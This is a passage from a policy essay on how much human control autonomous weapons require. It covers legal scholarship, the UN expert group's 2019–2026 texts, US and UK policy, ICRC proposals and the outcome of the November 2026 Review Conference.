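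A commander who spends a week on a directive may well think harder than an operator who has ten seconds to use a veto. But two differences weaken the analogy with medical directives. Patients make directives about their own bodies, whereas a weapon's directive governs force against people who never agreed to it. A doctor or relative can also interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, but nobody can do this for a drone without a communications link. In the Dutch triage experiment, software that followed preferences stated in advance did not produce decisions that matched people's values any better.

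Devitt offers the directive as a starting point and does not say what its legal or ethical limits should be. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. In one of her examples, the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, crosses the ocean by itself, but a remote operator takes over when it needs to avoid a collision.

### Being able to act on new facts

International humanitarian law does not prescribe any particular amount of human intervention. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland derives a minimum from the duties the law places on people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions to protect civilians, and those who carry it out must take "constant care". They can fulfil these duties only if they keep the practical ability to do so, which McFarland thinks depends on having enough information about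 the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough influence over the weapon to respond when circumstances change.

States accept missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that nobody watches, so requiring control after activation need not mean that every weapon must have a radio link. McFarland therefore treats the requirement as one of managing risk. Someone has to notice and respond to developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely. Autonomous weapons add their own risks, such as the behaviour of complex software, failures in situations that developers did not prepare for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

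Some invented numbers show how limits set before use and intervention during use can substitute for each other. Suppose each minute of searching by the drone carries a 1% chance of a wrong attack. An operator with a link would stop 77% of these attacks, the catch rate from the earlier trial, which reduces the chance to 0.23% a minute. The chance of at least one wrong attack is then:

| Length of search | Nobody can intervene | Operator can intervene |
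|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 45% | 13% |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 2% |

Cutting the search from an hour to ten minutes reduces the risk slightly more than adding the operator does. An army that cannot provide a reliable link can therefore compensate with tighter limits, although a shorter search will find fewer lawful targets. Using both measures reduces the risk much more than using either alone. If the enemy jams the link, only the time limit still helps.

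The law requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise the expected harm to civilians, as the 2018 blog post notes. This duty narrows an apparent loophole in McFarland's position. The law also asks attackers to do what is feasible, and a commander could claim that cancelling an attack was not feasible because the drone had no radio. But if the army had a recallable drone that could do the same job, the commander needs a good reason for sending the one without a radio.

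Supporters of advance control can reply that people need not intervene if the weapon responds correctly to new facts. McFarland accepts that autonomy may reduce the need for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely. Much of the disagreement is then about whether there is evidence that a particular weapon can respond correctly. A naval gun's software may be able to recognise everything that matters about an incoming missile, but the patrol drone's software cannot tell soldiers from farm workers, so it could not have detected the reason to call off the attack.

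### Different control for different uses

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini build this variation into their proposal. They want human control to prevent malfunctions from harming protected people, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a person rather than a machine makes decisions that affect life and dignity. No single arrangement achieves this for every weapon, so the rules would set a minimum level of control based on the weapon, its mission and its surroundings.

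Under their default, people would deliberate about and choose each target unless states had agreed on an exception for that kind of use. The clearest candidate for an exception is defence against incoming missiles or shells, where there may be time only for a veto. On a road with civilian traffic, the patrol drone would fall under the default, so the version without a link would not be allowed to fly there.

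Such a rule still depends on correct classification, and Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado in 2003. Circumstances can also change during a mission, for example when a ship leaves open water and enters a busy port. The strict default helps in unclear cases by requiring more control, but a slow decision about a possible missile may lead to deaths.

The proposal also requires governments to agree on a list of exceptions. Armed forces could adopt the same method without a treaty, but each would then write its own exceptions.

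### Whether the operator's choice is still a human one

McFarland assumes that intervention adds human judgement, as do Amoroso and Tamburrini. Schwarz doubts this, because the machine has already selected what operators see and influenced how they reason about it. In a 2021 study of air-defence systems, the political scientist Ingvild Bode and her co-author Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had left operators with a minimal but very demanding role, and that states had come to accept this role through practice without openly deciding that it was enough. If that is right, a treaty that requires "appropriate" interaction could legitimise whatever armies already do, and the operator's approval would make a machine's choice look like a person's.

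This is a serious objection to trusting a veto merely because it exists. Wood agrees that having a person in or on the loop doesn't establish real control, and acknowledges, citing Bode, that states' practice may fall short. But the objection also applies to advance control. Removing the operator would not eliminate the machine's influence, because a commander who sets a target profile before take-off may rely on intelligence that software has filtered, and may understand the drone no better than the operator does.

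The software's influence on the operator varies in strength, and trials with and without its labels can measure it. Bode and Schwarz give good reasons to demand evidence from such trials before counting an interaction as control. Where an army cannot produce that evidence, their argument supports banning that use of the weapon rather than abandoning supervision.

### What the UN expert group agreed

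In 2019, states in the UN weapons talks endorsed eleven guiding principles. Principle (c) calls for human–machine interaction that ensures compliance with international law. It adds that this interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent should depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. Programming and testing can therefore count as interaction, and the principle allows interaction during use without requiring it.

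Later drafts were more detailed. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the version of November 2024 included a ban on using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS said that such judgement and control "is needed", and that states "should" ensure it through five measures. All five leave room for control that ends at activation:

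| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Can people complete it before activation? |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | Yes, since the draft does not say when the assessment must take place |
| Effects that the responsible people can anticipate and control, for example by limiting target types, time, area and number of attacks | Yes |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself, including through real-time learning, without human intervention | Yes, if the parameters stay fixed |
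| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Yes, because a timer is enough |
| A defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects | Yes |

The drone without a link could satisfy every item on the list if it also had a reliable timer that disarmed it. The draft separately asked states to provide understandable interfaces, but an understandable interface could still stop working at take-off.

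The experts changed the text again before adopting it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later summarised the text for diplomats preparing the November conference. According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, the adopted elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people exercise them. His summary does not mention a duty to stay in contact with a weapon during an attack.

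The December draft asked states to ensure that people "understood" a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. In the final week, the chair said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the revised text required only that these things could be understood, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). His later summary uses the same weaker wording, which an army could satisfy by providing a good manual, even if the operator had not read it.

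The chair also explained which weapons the text covers. In another automatic UN transcript, from the session just before adoption, he says that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The original patrol drone would therefore probably be covered if its software could attack without approval, even if its crew always left that setting off. He also distinguished a category of targets, such as tanks, from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as one particular formation. A weapon that selects which of the tanks it finds to attack falls within the characterisation. His explanation implies that a weapon sent against a particular formation may not, which gives some weight to decisions made before launch.

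In the same session, Turkey stated that it did not read the references to control and human judgement as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that these references created no standard beyond existing law. No other delegation addressed the point before the chair suspended the meeting. Turkey's reading does not bind the others, but it fits the chair's summary. The agreed elements appear to require human control but treat interaction during use as one way to provide it.

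Governments still disagree about how much this leaves them to decide. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria insisted that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. It complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and the deletion of important paragraphs.

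### American and British policy

The interface rules in the US directive DoDD 3000.09 cover switching a weapon's functions on and off, but they do not guarantee that an operator can intervene during an attack. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Devitt quotes, includes weapons that an operator can override but is not limited to them. A weapon without an override can also qualify for approval.

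The directive's 2023 text requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must either end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The patrol drone's operator could decide over a link whether it should follow a lorry past the edge of its area, but without a link the drone would have to give up the attack.

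The rule covers only problems the weapon can detect. If farm workers climb into a lorry inside the permitted area and the software does not detect them, the drone will not stop or seek the operator's input. The rule's wording may also change in the update the president ordered in June 2026.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says that this could mean real-time supervision or control through the system's settings. The policy therefore does not require an operator to interact with the weapon during use if the settings give enough control in the context. A British commander could therefore decide that a person need not select each target.

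At the September 2026 talks, the British delegation welcomed the experts' work but expected lawyers and engineers to discuss further what its principles meant. Such discussions could make the term "context-appropriate" much more useful, for example by specifying which contexts call for a working recall order.

### What the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC has asked for more than these policies provide. According to Devitt, in 2021 it called for effective human supervision, timely intervention and the ability to deactivate autonomous weapons. These measures require interaction during use, at least for the weapons that the ICRC would not ban outright. However, the ICRC's recommendation to states has no legal force.

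In August 2026 the organisation concentrated on what a weapon may attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft then under discussion as a basis for negotiations. It urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control, and proposed two additions:

- a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people
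- a restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars

The second addition would make new facts matter in fewer cases, because such objects remain military throughout a mission. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

The first addition deals with people, whose legal status can change in a moment. It becomes unlawful to attack a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces, criminals or armed groups would acquire such weapons.

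Neither addition requires an operator to watch an attack. Both would make advance control safer by excluding the targets for which it is least reliable. But civilians can still be beside a tank that is a lawful target, so these restrictions would not remove the need to notice them.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The next decision was up to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts had met. The conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of 21 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

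States gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The report adds that most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one.

The experts are due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or take another legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for such negotiations.

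Because the convention works by consensus, a few states can block wording that most others support, whether it concerns the rules on control or their legal form. A state that wanted to require a working recall order for every attack would need the agreement of states that regard limits set before launch as sufficient. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a possible alternative, according to Anews. States could negotiate a stricter treaty there without unanimous support, but it would not bind those that refused to join.
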